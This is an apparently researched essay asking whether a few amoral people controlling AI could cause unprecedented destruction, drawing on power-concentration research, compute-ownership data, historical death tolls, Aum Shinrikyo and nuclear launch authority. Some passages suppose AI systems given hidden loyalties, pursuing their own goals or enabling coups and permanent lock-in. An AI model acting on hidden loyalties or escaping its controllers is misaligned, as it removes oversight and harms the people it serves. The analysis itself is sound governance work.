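# Could a small group of amoral people in control of AI wield destructive power without precedent?

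## What exactly is the claim?

A small number of companies and governments control the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have begun to ask what their leaders could do with it. Most of this work belongs to AI governance, the field that studies how societies should make decisions about AI, but historians, political theorists and two popes have also taken part. Much of the discussion concerns politics and money, such as whether AI could help somebody carry out a coup or build a monopoly. But some people fear that a few company heads, rulers or commanders without moral restraint could soon do harm on a scale previously known only from myth.

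People who voice this fear tend to conflate several claims, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the others. For instance, one company, Nvidia, designs most of the world's AI chips, which is good evidence of concentrated control over an industry but poor evidence that anyone could use those chips to kill millions of people.

### The parts of the claim

The claim breaks into four parts, and it is true only if all four hold at once.

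- A few people decide what the most advanced AI does. "The few" are heads of AI companies, heads of government, military commanders and the closest circle around each of them.
- The AI does what they want. If it does not, they have a dangerous machine on their hands, which is a different problem from having power.
- No moral consideration holds them back. "Amoral" means exactly this. A zealot who kills for a cause believes, wrongly, that a terrible act is right, and so he is not amoral, however much harm he does.
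- They can destroy more than any earlier group could. Destructive power is the ability to kill, maim or ruin on a large scale.

Removing one part of the claim usually leaves a recognisable worry, but one that calls for a different remedy. If control of AI spreads to millions of people, the danger is that many of them will have cheap weapons. If the few people in control have consciences, they may still do terrible things out of bad judgement or bad beliefs, as many people in history have.

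The part about morals also differs from the rest of the claim because it concerns what people would do, rather than what they could do. Amorality removes a restraint on destruction but doesn't supply a motive for it. An amoral ruler who lives off his subjects' taxes and labour has a selfish reason to keep them alive. Lack of restraint would lead him to destroy only if combined with fear of rivals, a desire for revenge, indifference to side effects, or a situation in which he no longer needs his subjects. C. S. Lewis, who worried in the 1940s about people who had abandoned morality altogether, thought that impulse alone would supply their motive.

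### Destroying, ruling and ruling permanently

Most later writers on power start from the definition by the German sociologist Max Weber. As *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) quotes it, power is the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Weber added that the basis of this probability does not matter. It can be money, fear, affection or an army, and the definition does not exclude machines.

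Weber used a separate word for ruling, *Herrschaft*, usually translated as "domination". He defined it as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A man who blows up a dam has carried out his will despite resistance, but nobody has obeyed him, and the destruction doesn't enable him to collect a tax or appoint a judge.

Destroying, ruling and ruling permanently are separate abilities. To destroy, a group needs a weapon, a way to deliver it and enough secrecy or speed to avoid being caught first. To rule, it needs daily obedience from people or from something that does their work. To rule permanently, it must also survive everything that has ended governments before, including rivals, revolts, foreign enemies and the ruler's own death. A group could have one of these abilities without the others. Much of the writing on AI and power is about ruling, temporarily or permanently,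 and treating it as evidence about mass killing overstates what has been shown.

Stead and Hobbs, two researchers in AI governance, give the most careful definition of the political danger. They slightly simplify Weber's definition of power to mean the ability to secure the outcomes an actor favours, even when others resist. They then define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario with three components.

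The first is acquisition, meaning that AI must be what enables one actor or a small group to gain the power. Stead and Hobbs describe several routes. A company or country might build a lead in AI slowly, or quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development by doing AI research. Someone might also take control of AI systems suddenly by hacking them, giving them hidden loyalties or seizing them by force. Other routes are controlling chips and data centres, and combining ordinary AI with an advantage that only some actors have, such as a government's existing security services.

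The actor must also use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by military force or by controlling what they know and believe. An actor who holds such power but doesn't use it does not meet the definition.

The last component is entrenchment, which other writers call lock-in. The result must be "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Stead and Hobbs list five ways in which this could happen:

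- Loyal AI could take over from the ruling coalition, the officials, officers and backers whose support a leader needs to stay in office.
- Automation could strip ordinary people of the leverage they have had as workers, customers, soldiers and civil servants.
- A lead in AI that feeds on itself could shut out the rival countries or companies that might otherwise bring a leader down.
- Values that somebody has built into AI systems could outlast that person, where death or changing opinion once brought new leadership.
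- A society could come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not afford to switch them off.

This definition doesn't require anyone to die. A regime could disempower most of humanity for centuries, feed everybody well and still satisfy all three components. The definition also excludes some cases of unprecedented destructive power. If a dozen people used AI to design and release a disease that killed a billion others, and then died of it themselves, they would fall outside the definition because they entrenched nothing.

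The two dangers overlap in places. Stead and Hobbs count a military lead large enough to cancel out other countries' deterrents as a form of disempowerment, and an actor with such a lead could destroy in order to rule. A secure ruler, in turn, has fewer people around who could stop a massacre. In an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power, AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Research on such coups is relevant to destruction because the people AI replaces could have refused to take part in either.

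### Three senses of "without precedent"

An event can be unprecedented in one respect and ordinary in another. Three measures matter for this claim.

The simplest measure is total harm, meaning the number of people killed or some wider count of lives ruined. Because about eight billion people are now alive, an event could kill more people than any before it, yet a smaller share of humanity than some medieval wars did.

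Harm per participant is *H*/*N*, where *H* is the number of deaths and *N* is the number of people whose cooperation the killing required. If a regime kills ten million people with the help of a million soldiers, guards and clerks, the ratio is 10. If fifty people with advanced AI later kill a hundred thousand, the ratio is 2,000. Their death toll is a hundredth of the regime's, but their harm per participant is two hundred times higher and would be unprecedented.

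The answer depends heavily on who is counted in *N*. Every killing with a rifle needed miners, steelworkers and factory workers, and every use of AI needs chipmakers and power station workers. If all of them count, neither is ever the work of a small group. It is more useful to count only the people who could have stopped or reduced the harm by refusing at the time, and who knew enough to have a reason to refuse. This rule includes a camp guard but excludes an engineer who designed a general-purpose chip three years earlier.

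Permanence concerns whether anyone can undo the result. Deaths can't be undone, but populations recover and regimes fall, and humanity has so far outlasted every catastrophe it has caused. Human extinction could change that, and so could an order of the kind that Stead and Hobbs define. Permanence is the hardest of the three measures to test, because every tyranny so far has ended or is still fairly young. We can study why permanent rule has always failed, but we have no example of it succeeding.

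AI most directly affects harm per participant, because it can do work that people used to do. A claim about unprecedented total harm is much harder to support, because states killed on an enormous scale in the twentieth century without AI, and nuclear weapons already allow a small number of people to cause vast harm. Someone who calls the power of today's AI companies "unprecedented" may be right on only one of these measures.

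### AI that does as its controllers wish

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those their makers have not released. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The claim is much more plausible for superintelligence, which could in principle plan a war, design its weapons and run its logistics. Arguments about small groups controlling AI often switch between the two. Readers can infer little about what a company head could do this year from a forecast about superintelligence, or about superintelligence from the limits of this year's systems.

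In either case, the claim assumes that the AI obeys. Some researchers use "aligned" to mean that an AI has good values. Here it means that the AI reliably does what the people who control it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Alignment in this sense makes a small group more dangerous, because it gives them a reliable tool.

The assumption that AI obeys the people in charge could fail in several ways. If AI pursued its own goals, the small group would have no more control than anyone else. The harm might be as great or greater, but the group's morals would matter mainly for how carefully it had built and tested the system. If AI refused murderous orders, it would limit what the group could do, much as a reluctant officer does. AI could also have hidden loyalties and obey someone other than the people who appear to be in charge. The claim could then still be true of a group that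 nobody has identified.

### What "only in myth" refers to

Two Greek stories stand behind the comparison with myth, and they illustrate different parts of the claim.

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia and is an ancestor of Gyges. After an earthquake, the shepherd climbs down into a chasm and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal, kill and do as they pleased, because people behave justly only for fear of the consequences of being caught. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake, even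 for someone with such a ring.

The ring lets its wearer do wrong without being punished, and Glaucon's story is about how that changes his behavior. The story involves little destruction, since the shepherd kills only one man, and even with the ring he needs an accomplice inside the palace.

The story of Phaethon illustrates the destruction in the claim. In Ovid's version, the boy wants proof that the sun god is his father, and the god rashly swears to give him any gift he likes. Phaethon asks to drive the chariot of the sun for a day. His father begs him to choose something else but is bound by his oath. The horses feel a weak hand on the reins and bolt. The chariot plunges towards the earth, sets forests and cities on fire and turns Libya into desert, until Jupiter kills Phaethon with a thunderbolt to save what is left.

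The historian Yuval Noah Harari retells this story at the start of *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, as an early warning against taking up powers that one cannot control. He then criticises such myths for giving one person enormous power and blaming the disaster on that person's pride, because he thinks human power has always come from large numbers of people working together. If he is right about the past, no real person has ever been in Phaethon's position, and the central question is whether AI could put someone there.

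The fear about AI combines parts of both stories. Phaethon means no harm and cannot control his horses, so he is closer to the head of a company that has lost control of its AI than to a tyrant. Those who fear a small group imagine people who escape consequences as the shepherd does, can do damage as widely as Phaethon, and have an AI that obeys them. They also imagine that no one could stop these people the way Jupiter stopped Phaethon.

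### The worry in two papal letters

The modern form of this worry predates the current AI industry. In *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) devoted mainly to the environment, Pope Francis (2015) wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of human DNA had given humanity more power over itself than ever before. More precisely, he wrote, the power belonged to those with the knowledge and above all the money to use these tools. His examples of its use were the atomic bombs of the Second World War and the technology with which Nazi, Communist and other totalitarian regimes killed millions. He asked in whose hands this power lies, or will end up, and warned that "it is extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it."

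The passage contains much of the present claim, including the small group and the scale. But large states with armies, ministries and police forces did the killing in Francis's examples, so the examples are evidence of how much harm is possible, not that a few people could cause it without such help. Francis was also criticizing a whole age, whose technology had grown without a matching growth in "human responsibility, values and conscience", rather than a small circle of amoral men. For this he drew on Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian who made the argument in *The End of the Modern World* in 1950, five years after the first atomic bombs. Francis still thought that people were free to limit and direct technology.

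Francis's list included information technology but did not mention AI by name. His successor devoted an encyclical to AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, and its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican announced it ten days later. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conflict between capital and labour in the industrial age. The choice of anniversary links AI to the factory system, as a technology that raises the question of what its owners owe to everyone else.

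The two letters are evidence of how widely and for how long people have shared this worry. A pope has no special authority on the separate question of what AI can do.

### Who the few are today

Control over AI begins with hardware. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is smaller, but it reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

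The finished chips go mostly to a few American companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch doubts that it reaches the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

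Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate, since it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5 percent between them. The figure may come from the broader cloud market. According to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, the same three companies took 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, spending that also covers ordinary storage and web hosting.

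Owning the chips is also different from deciding what the best AI does with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

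| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Google's quarter of the world's capacity was equivalent to about 5 million, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The five developers were therefore using roughly 30 percent of the total. The rest ran other companies' AI, advertising systems and search features, among other things. The five developers' share may well be rising, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled.

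These concentrations are very high by the standards of most industries, but no single person controls every layer. The head of OpenAI depends on cloud companies that could cut off his supply of computing power, the cloud companies depend on Nvidia, and Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan. Governments can intervene at every layer. American export controls have already limited Nvidia's sales to China, and Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the struggles to come. The small group would therefore have to include the heads of the five developers and of the main cloud and chip companies, the leaders of the United States and China, the commanders who use the systems, and the closest advisers of each. That is perhaps one or two hundred people, many of them rivals.

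## How much have rulers and small groups destroyed in the past?

Rulers have killed tens of millions of people without AI, so a few people with AI would have to be able to kill even more for their destructive power to be unprecedented. The exact threshold is uncertain because historians' estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of two or more for most of the worst cases, and by a factor of ten for some.

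### How historians count the dead

Killers seldom keep honest records, but Soviet officials recorded 799,455 executions between 1921 and 1953. Historians have been able to study such files since the archives opened in 1991. Such records are most reliable for shootings and least reliable for deaths from hunger, because few officials write down who starved at home, especially if they might be blamed.

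For conquests and famines, historians compare populations instead. The crudest method subtracts a later census from an earlier one, and so counts as dead everybody who fled or hid from the tax collector. Demographers who study the twentieth century prefer to estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = the sum, over all the years of the disaster, of *P* × (*m* − *m*₀)

Here *P* is the population in a given year, *m* is that year's death rate, and *m*₀ is the death rate expected without the disaster. All three are uncertain in a country with poor records, and *m*₀ is always partly a guess because it describes something that didn't happen.

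Even if we knew exactly how many people had died, we would still have to decide which deaths to attribute to a ruler. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel used a very broad definition of "democide", the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents. He included deaths in labour camps and in famines that a government caused or ignored, but left out soldiers killed in international wars. Barbara Harff, a genocide scholar who reviewed the book, gives his total as 169 million people between 1900 and 1986. He later raised it to 262 million, in part by increasing his figure for colonial rule. He also added tens of millions of deaths from the Chinese famine of 1959–61 after changing his mind and deciding that the government had intended them.

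Harff complained in her first review that Rummel almost always chose figures near the highest guesses. She has since become more sympathetic, because nobody can collect flawless data on the whole world. Still, estimates can vary widely, as they do for Cambodia. Rummel attributed nearly 3.2 million deaths there to democide between 1967 and 1987. Harff first estimated 1.9 to 3 million deaths for the four years of Khmer Rouge rule, then lowered her estimate after reading a CIA population study that pointed to 1.2 or 1.3 million.

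### The Mongol conquests

The Mongols may have killed a larger share of humanity than any government since. The historian Frank McLynn (2015), in *The brutal brilliance of Genghis Khan*, attributes 35 to 37 million deaths to Genghis Khan and his sons. That would be about 9 percent of the world's population at the time, which was perhaps 400 million. The same share today would be more than 700 million people.

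Most of that total is an estimate based on other wars. McLynn puts the deaths in Europe at about a million and those in what are now Iran and Afghanistan at 2.5 million. About 30 million of the rest come from the war of 1211–34 against the Jin dynasty in northern China, a region whose population he can only place between 60 and 90 million. Scholars arrive at 30 million by looking at other long wars in China, such as An Lushan's revolt in the eighth century (26 million deaths, according to McLynn) and the Taiping rebellion in the nineteenth (30 million). But the figure for An Lushan's revolt depends heavily on a collapse in the number of people on the tax registers, and a state that has lost control of its provinces also loses track of who lives in them. Using that revolt to estimate deaths in the Mongol wars carries the same error into the new estimate.

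A still higher figure of 40 to 60 million goes back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history and has the same weakness. Chinese dynasties reportedly counted about 120 million subjects before the conquest, and the census of 1300 found about 60 million. But John Durand, whose compilation McEvedy and Jones used for China, had already warned that the Mongol censuses were probably very incomplete. Some historians also blame plague for much of the real decline.

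The Mongols were few. Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, estimates that Genghis's army in 1211 had about 105,000 men, every able-bodied man in a population of about 700,000. McLynn allows for a larger population, but no more than two million. Later Mongol armies also included soldiers from conquered peoples.

### The Congo Free State

Leopold II of Belgium came closer than anyone else in modern history to being the sole owner of a country. He had absolute control of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and, according to The New York Review of Books, called himself its "proprietor", though he never went there.

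*Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) explains how the Congo Free State made its money. In 1891 the state claimed all "vacant" land, including most of the forests where wild rubber grew. It leased large areas to companies it partly owned, and it demanded rubber from the inhabitants as a tax. In one company's territory, each man owed four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind, and each trading post kept about eighty riflemen to put down resistance. The state's soldiers and the companies' men also took hostages, and they burned the crops and houses of villages that repeatedly failed to deliver.

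Officials took the first census of the Congo in 1924 and put the population at about 10 million. In 1919 a Belgian commission had judged that the population had halved since the start of Leopold's rule. The writer Adam Hochschild combined the two figures and concluded that the population had fallen by about 10 million. But the commission relied on figures from the rubber districts, and officials of the time expected to find decline. Sanderson (2000), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, found fears of depopulation in nearly all Belgian colonial writing on population. Sanderson later modelled which population histories were demographically possible. He estimated the population in 1885 at 10 to 15 million and the loss at one to five million, and thought the lower end the most reasonable.

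Roes calls the two camps in this dispute maximalists and agnostics, and is dissatisfied with both. He doubts that anyone will ever establish a firm total, but he is certain that the collapse was severe and reached well beyond the rubber districts. Historians also cannot neatly separate its causes. Sleeping sickness and smallpox probably killed more people than bullets, but the diseases spread along the state's new routes and struck people whom forced labour had left hungry and exhausted.

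Leopold needed Congolese labour, so he had a selfish reason to keep his subjects alive, but this did not protect them. His agents earned more if they delivered more rubber, and villagers' deaths reduced the king's future revenue rather than the agents'.

### Stalin and Hitler

*The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reprints Rummel's totals by ruler, which put Stalin first with over 42 million deaths and Hitler third with nearly 21 million. Historians who have worked in the archives give much lower figures for Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2011 that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million noncombatants, and Hitler's about 11 million. Including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and camps raised his estimates to about 9 million for Stalin and more than 12 million for Hitler.

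Estimates of how many people Stalin killed differ mostly because they rely on different evidence. Rummel published his book on Soviet killing in 1990, when scholars still depended on émigrés' testimony and on guesses about the size of the camps. The archives that opened a year later contain records of around 1.5 to 1.7 million deaths in the Gulag. Those records are incomplete, partly because camp commanders released prisoners who were about to die, but nobody has found evidence of enough unrecorded deaths to support Rummel's total.

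Most of Stalin's victims starved. Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1930–33 range from 5.7 to 8.7 million, out of a population of about 160 million. The census of January 1937 found 162 million people, well below what the government had expected. The government declared the results harmful and arrested the people responsible for them.

Historians still dispute whether Stalin murdered those who starved. Snyder counts about 3.3 million deaths in Soviet Ukraine as deliberate, because the regime knew by the end of 1932 that people were dying and kept taking their grain and stopping them from leaving. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who worked in the same archives, found no plan to starve the peasants. They blame leaders who forced the pace of industrialisation and understood little about farming.

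The gap in the German case has more to do with definitions. Harff counts about 5.5 million Holocaust victims, meaning Jews, Roma and others killed for belonging to a group. Many historians put the number of Jewish victims alone closer to six million, around two-thirds of Europe's Jews. Neither figure includes the roughly three million Soviet prisoners of war who died in German captivity, most of them from hunger, exposure and disease. Rummel included them, along with several other groups, and Harff thinks this is a merit of his broad definition.

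### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to turn China into an industrial and fully collectivised country within a few years. His campaign led to the deadliest famine on record. Estimates of the death toll range from 3.5 to 55 million, in a population of about 650 million. China's official death rates imply about 15 million. Yang Jisheng, a journalist at the state news agency who used his position to get into provincial archives, arrived at 36 million in *Tombstone*. The historian Frank Dikötter put the toll at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

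Dikötter started from the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of about 32 million deaths, which was compiled from county histories. He scaled it up because reports that party committees and the police had written for their superiors gave higher numbers. He also estimated that officials and militiamen beat or tortured at least 2.5 million of the victims to death.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected to Dikötter's assumption that about 10 Chinese in every thousand would have died in a normal year. Ó Gráda thought the rate had been around 25 per thousand just after the revolution, and that no government could have cut it to 10 in under a decade. With 650 million people and four years of famine, raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand lowers the estimated toll by 2.6 million, so raising it from 10 to 15 lowers the toll by 13 million.

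The lowest estimates rely on the work of Sun Jingxian, a Chinese mathematician who argues that most of the missing people had moved and dropped off the household registers. Few specialists accept this. Most serious estimates fall between 15 and 45 million deaths, and even the low end is above Snyder's higher figure for Hitler.

### How much was one person's doing?

Rummel's explanation for all of this was that "the problem is power." Harff answers that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka had an elected government when military squads killed 13,000 to 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement in 1989 and 1990. Harff attributes the largest tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia, to rulers who tried to remake society to fit an ideology.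 She also cites research linking mass killing to civil war and the aftermath of abrupt changes of power.

Individual rulers still mattered a great deal. In July 1937 Stalin's Politburo approved an order that set regional quotas totaling about 75,000 executions. Local police chiefs asked for higher quotas, Moscow usually agreed, and by late 1938 the police had shot nearly 390,000 people under that order. Stalin started the operation and could have stopped it at any time, as he eventually did, but he did not have to push his officials to exceed their quotas. The Holocaust is at least as hard to imagine without Hitler as this operation is without Stalin. Yet most of the Jews Hitler killed had lived outside Germany, and he could reach them only because his armies had conquered much of Europe.

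Mao's case is the most mixed. In 1959 he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and the worst of the famine followed. But losses differed widely between provinces under the same chairman and the same policies. About 18 percent of people died in Anhui and about 8 percent in Hunan. Some provincial leaders took more grain than others, and many officials overstated harvests, which led the state to requisition grain that did not exist. Early in 1962 other leaders forced a retreat and pushed Mao aside for a time.

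Dikötter's critics also think he made Mao's actions look more deliberate than they were. Dikötter quoted Mao as telling a 1959 meeting that it was better to let half the people die so that the rest could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, a historian who examined the record of the meeting, concluded that Mao was speaking figuratively about cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Mao wanted steel and grain, and he got less of both than he had planned. The famine is good evidence of how much harm one ruler's policies can do, but weak evidence that Mao could have chosen a death toll and brought it about.

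Roes makes a similar case about the Congo. He thinks historians have focused too much on Leopold's character and motives, because raiders and slave traders were devastating the region before he arrived and forced labour continued after Belgium took the colony from him. Leopold set the incentives and the demands, but company agents, soldiers, sentries and allied chiefs decided how to meet those demands, often thousands of kilometres from anyone who could have overruled them.

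### Aum Shinrikyo

All of these rulers had an army or a party behind them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the best-documented attempt at mass destruction by a small group without a state. Much of what outsiders know about its weapons comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses these interviews.

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder was a partly blind acupuncturist who took the name Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. The violence also grew gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed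 the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars running for parliament and won hardly any votes. Soon afterwards Asahara turned to weapons of mass destruction.

He had resources that few criminals can match. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and constructed buildings to make them in. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral study in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the rest of the work as a complex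 engineering effort, though some of it was fantasy. Members bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium for a bomb, and travelled to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's papers on machines that could cause earthquakes.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to make biological weapons from a bacterial toxin and from anthrax. Members sprayed the material from trucks and from the roof of one of the cult's buildings. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill, not even the several members who exposed themselves by accident. Neighbours complained about the smell from the roof, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attacks of 1995. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

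The chemical programme worked better. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, about five years into the group's effort to bring about the end of the world, they released it on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. In 2004 a Tokyo court convicted Asahara for his role in 27 deaths in all.

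Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview study, put the difference between the two programmes down to skill. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said at the launch of the study's first edition, but with biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Specialists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up through practice and cannot easily write down. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria. Secrecy made the problem worse. The cult avoided ordinary scientific suppliers for fear that the police would trace its purchases. It also limited the crimes to about a dozen trusted members, so it could hardly recruit a bacteriologist openly.

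Bleek thinks that even if Aum had solved the problem that most likely defeated it, several other problems would have stopped it. But he also thinks it failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult. Its members lost interest quickly, sprayed their supposed toxin even though it had not harmed the mice they tested it on, and were fascinated by plasma guns. A patient and better organised group might have got further. Aum's failure shows that money, secrecy and a few science graduates are not enough to make a biological weapon, but a single case cannot show how much more a group would need.

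Small groups have killed more people with simpler methods, such as crashing airliners that others had built. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers, with perhaps a few dozen planners and helpers, killed 2,977 people. In 2015 a co-pilot locked himself in the cockpit and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing the other 149 people on board.

### Deaths per participant

Harm per participant is even harder to estimate than total harm, because nobody has a full count of participants for any of the large regimes.

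For the Mongols, the low figure in the table below is the size of the army in 1211, and the high figure is 500,000 soldiers over three decades. Leopold's army had more than 19,000 men by the late 1890s, under at most 1,500 officials. The high figure of 50,000 allows for company sentries and turnover. Historians' estimates of the number of Germans who took a direct part in killing Jews start at about 200,000. Estimates that include the organisers reach about half a million. The figures for the Soviet Union and China assume that between a tenth and all of the members of each country's Communist Party took part. The Soviet party had about 3.5 million members and candidates in 1933, and the Chinese party had about 13 million members in 1959.

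The ratios are therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Still, they do not rise with the death tolls. The Great Leap may have killed more people than anything else in the table, but it has one of the lowest ratios because it needed officials in every village. The ratios are highest where disease and hunger did much of the killing, as in the Congo and probably in China under the Mongols, or where the killers seized a powerful machine that other people had built.

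To set a record for total deaths, a small group with AI would have to kill more than about 45 million people. To exceed the share of humanity that the Mongols may have killed, it would have to kill more than 700 million. It could set a record for deaths per participant with far fewer, because the highest figure is around 150 in the well-documented cases, or perhaps 500 if the highest estimate for the Congo is right. The table leaves out nuclear weapons, which need very few people at the moment of use.

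| Case | Deaths | Share of population | People who took part | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests, 1206–42 | 35–37 million, mostly by analogy | About 9% of the world | 105,000–500,000 | 70–350 |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | 1–10 million (population decline) | 7–50% of the Congo | 20,000–50,000 | 20–500 |
| Stalin's famines and terror | 6–9 million | 4–6% of the Soviet Union | 350,000–3.5 million | 2–25 |
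| Nazi mass killings | 11–21 million, of whom 5.5–6 million in the Holocaust | 0.5–0.9% of the world; two-thirds of Europe's Jews | 200,000–500,000 (Holocaust only) | 11–30 (Holocaust only) |
| Great Leap Forward, 1958–62 | 15–45 million | 2–7% of China | 1.3–13 million | 1–35 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | Negligible | 19–50 | 60–160 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1989–95 | 27 | Negligible | About 12 | About 2 |

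## Do nuclear weapons already give a few people this power?

Since about 1960 a handful of leaders have been able to order the deaths of hundreds of millions of people within hours. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the White House in 1961 the existing plan would kill about 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China almost at once. He put the eventual toll worldwide at around 600 million. Stalin, Hitler and Mao needed years and vast numbers of helpers to kill tens of millions. If a president can kill far more with a phone call, the people who control AI can hardly be the first small group with such power.

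### How one person came to have the authority

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike. This arrangement, called sole authority, began as a restraint. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), by Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, traces its history. President Truman did not give the order to bomb Hiroshima. His secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved a directive that listed four cities and told the air force to drop more bombs as they became ready. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's part "one of noninterference".

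The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 the National Security Council made presidential control formal policy, after Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb.

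The main argument for sole authority today is that a president may have to respond before enemy missiles land. In the 1950s the same concern led Eisenhower to let some commanders who came under attack use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders in 1968. The last known delegation of authority to a commander ended in 1992, so fewer Americans can start a nuclear war today than in 1960.

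### From the order to the launch

The procedure is fastest when the military believes that an attack is under way. Knight-Boyle describes these steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches. Officers in Colorado and Nebraska judge whether the warning is real, and a conference call brings in the president and any advisers who can be reached. He has less than ten minutes to decide.
2. A military aide who is always near the president opens a briefcase known as the "football". It holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack options. The president can choose one, ask for a different plan or wait.
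3. The president reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", to the command centre at the Pentagon. The code only proves who he is and does not unlock any weapon.
4. The command centre turns his order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it can send out within a minute.
5. Launch crews compare codes in the message with codes from their own safes, enter the number of the attack plan and turn their keys.

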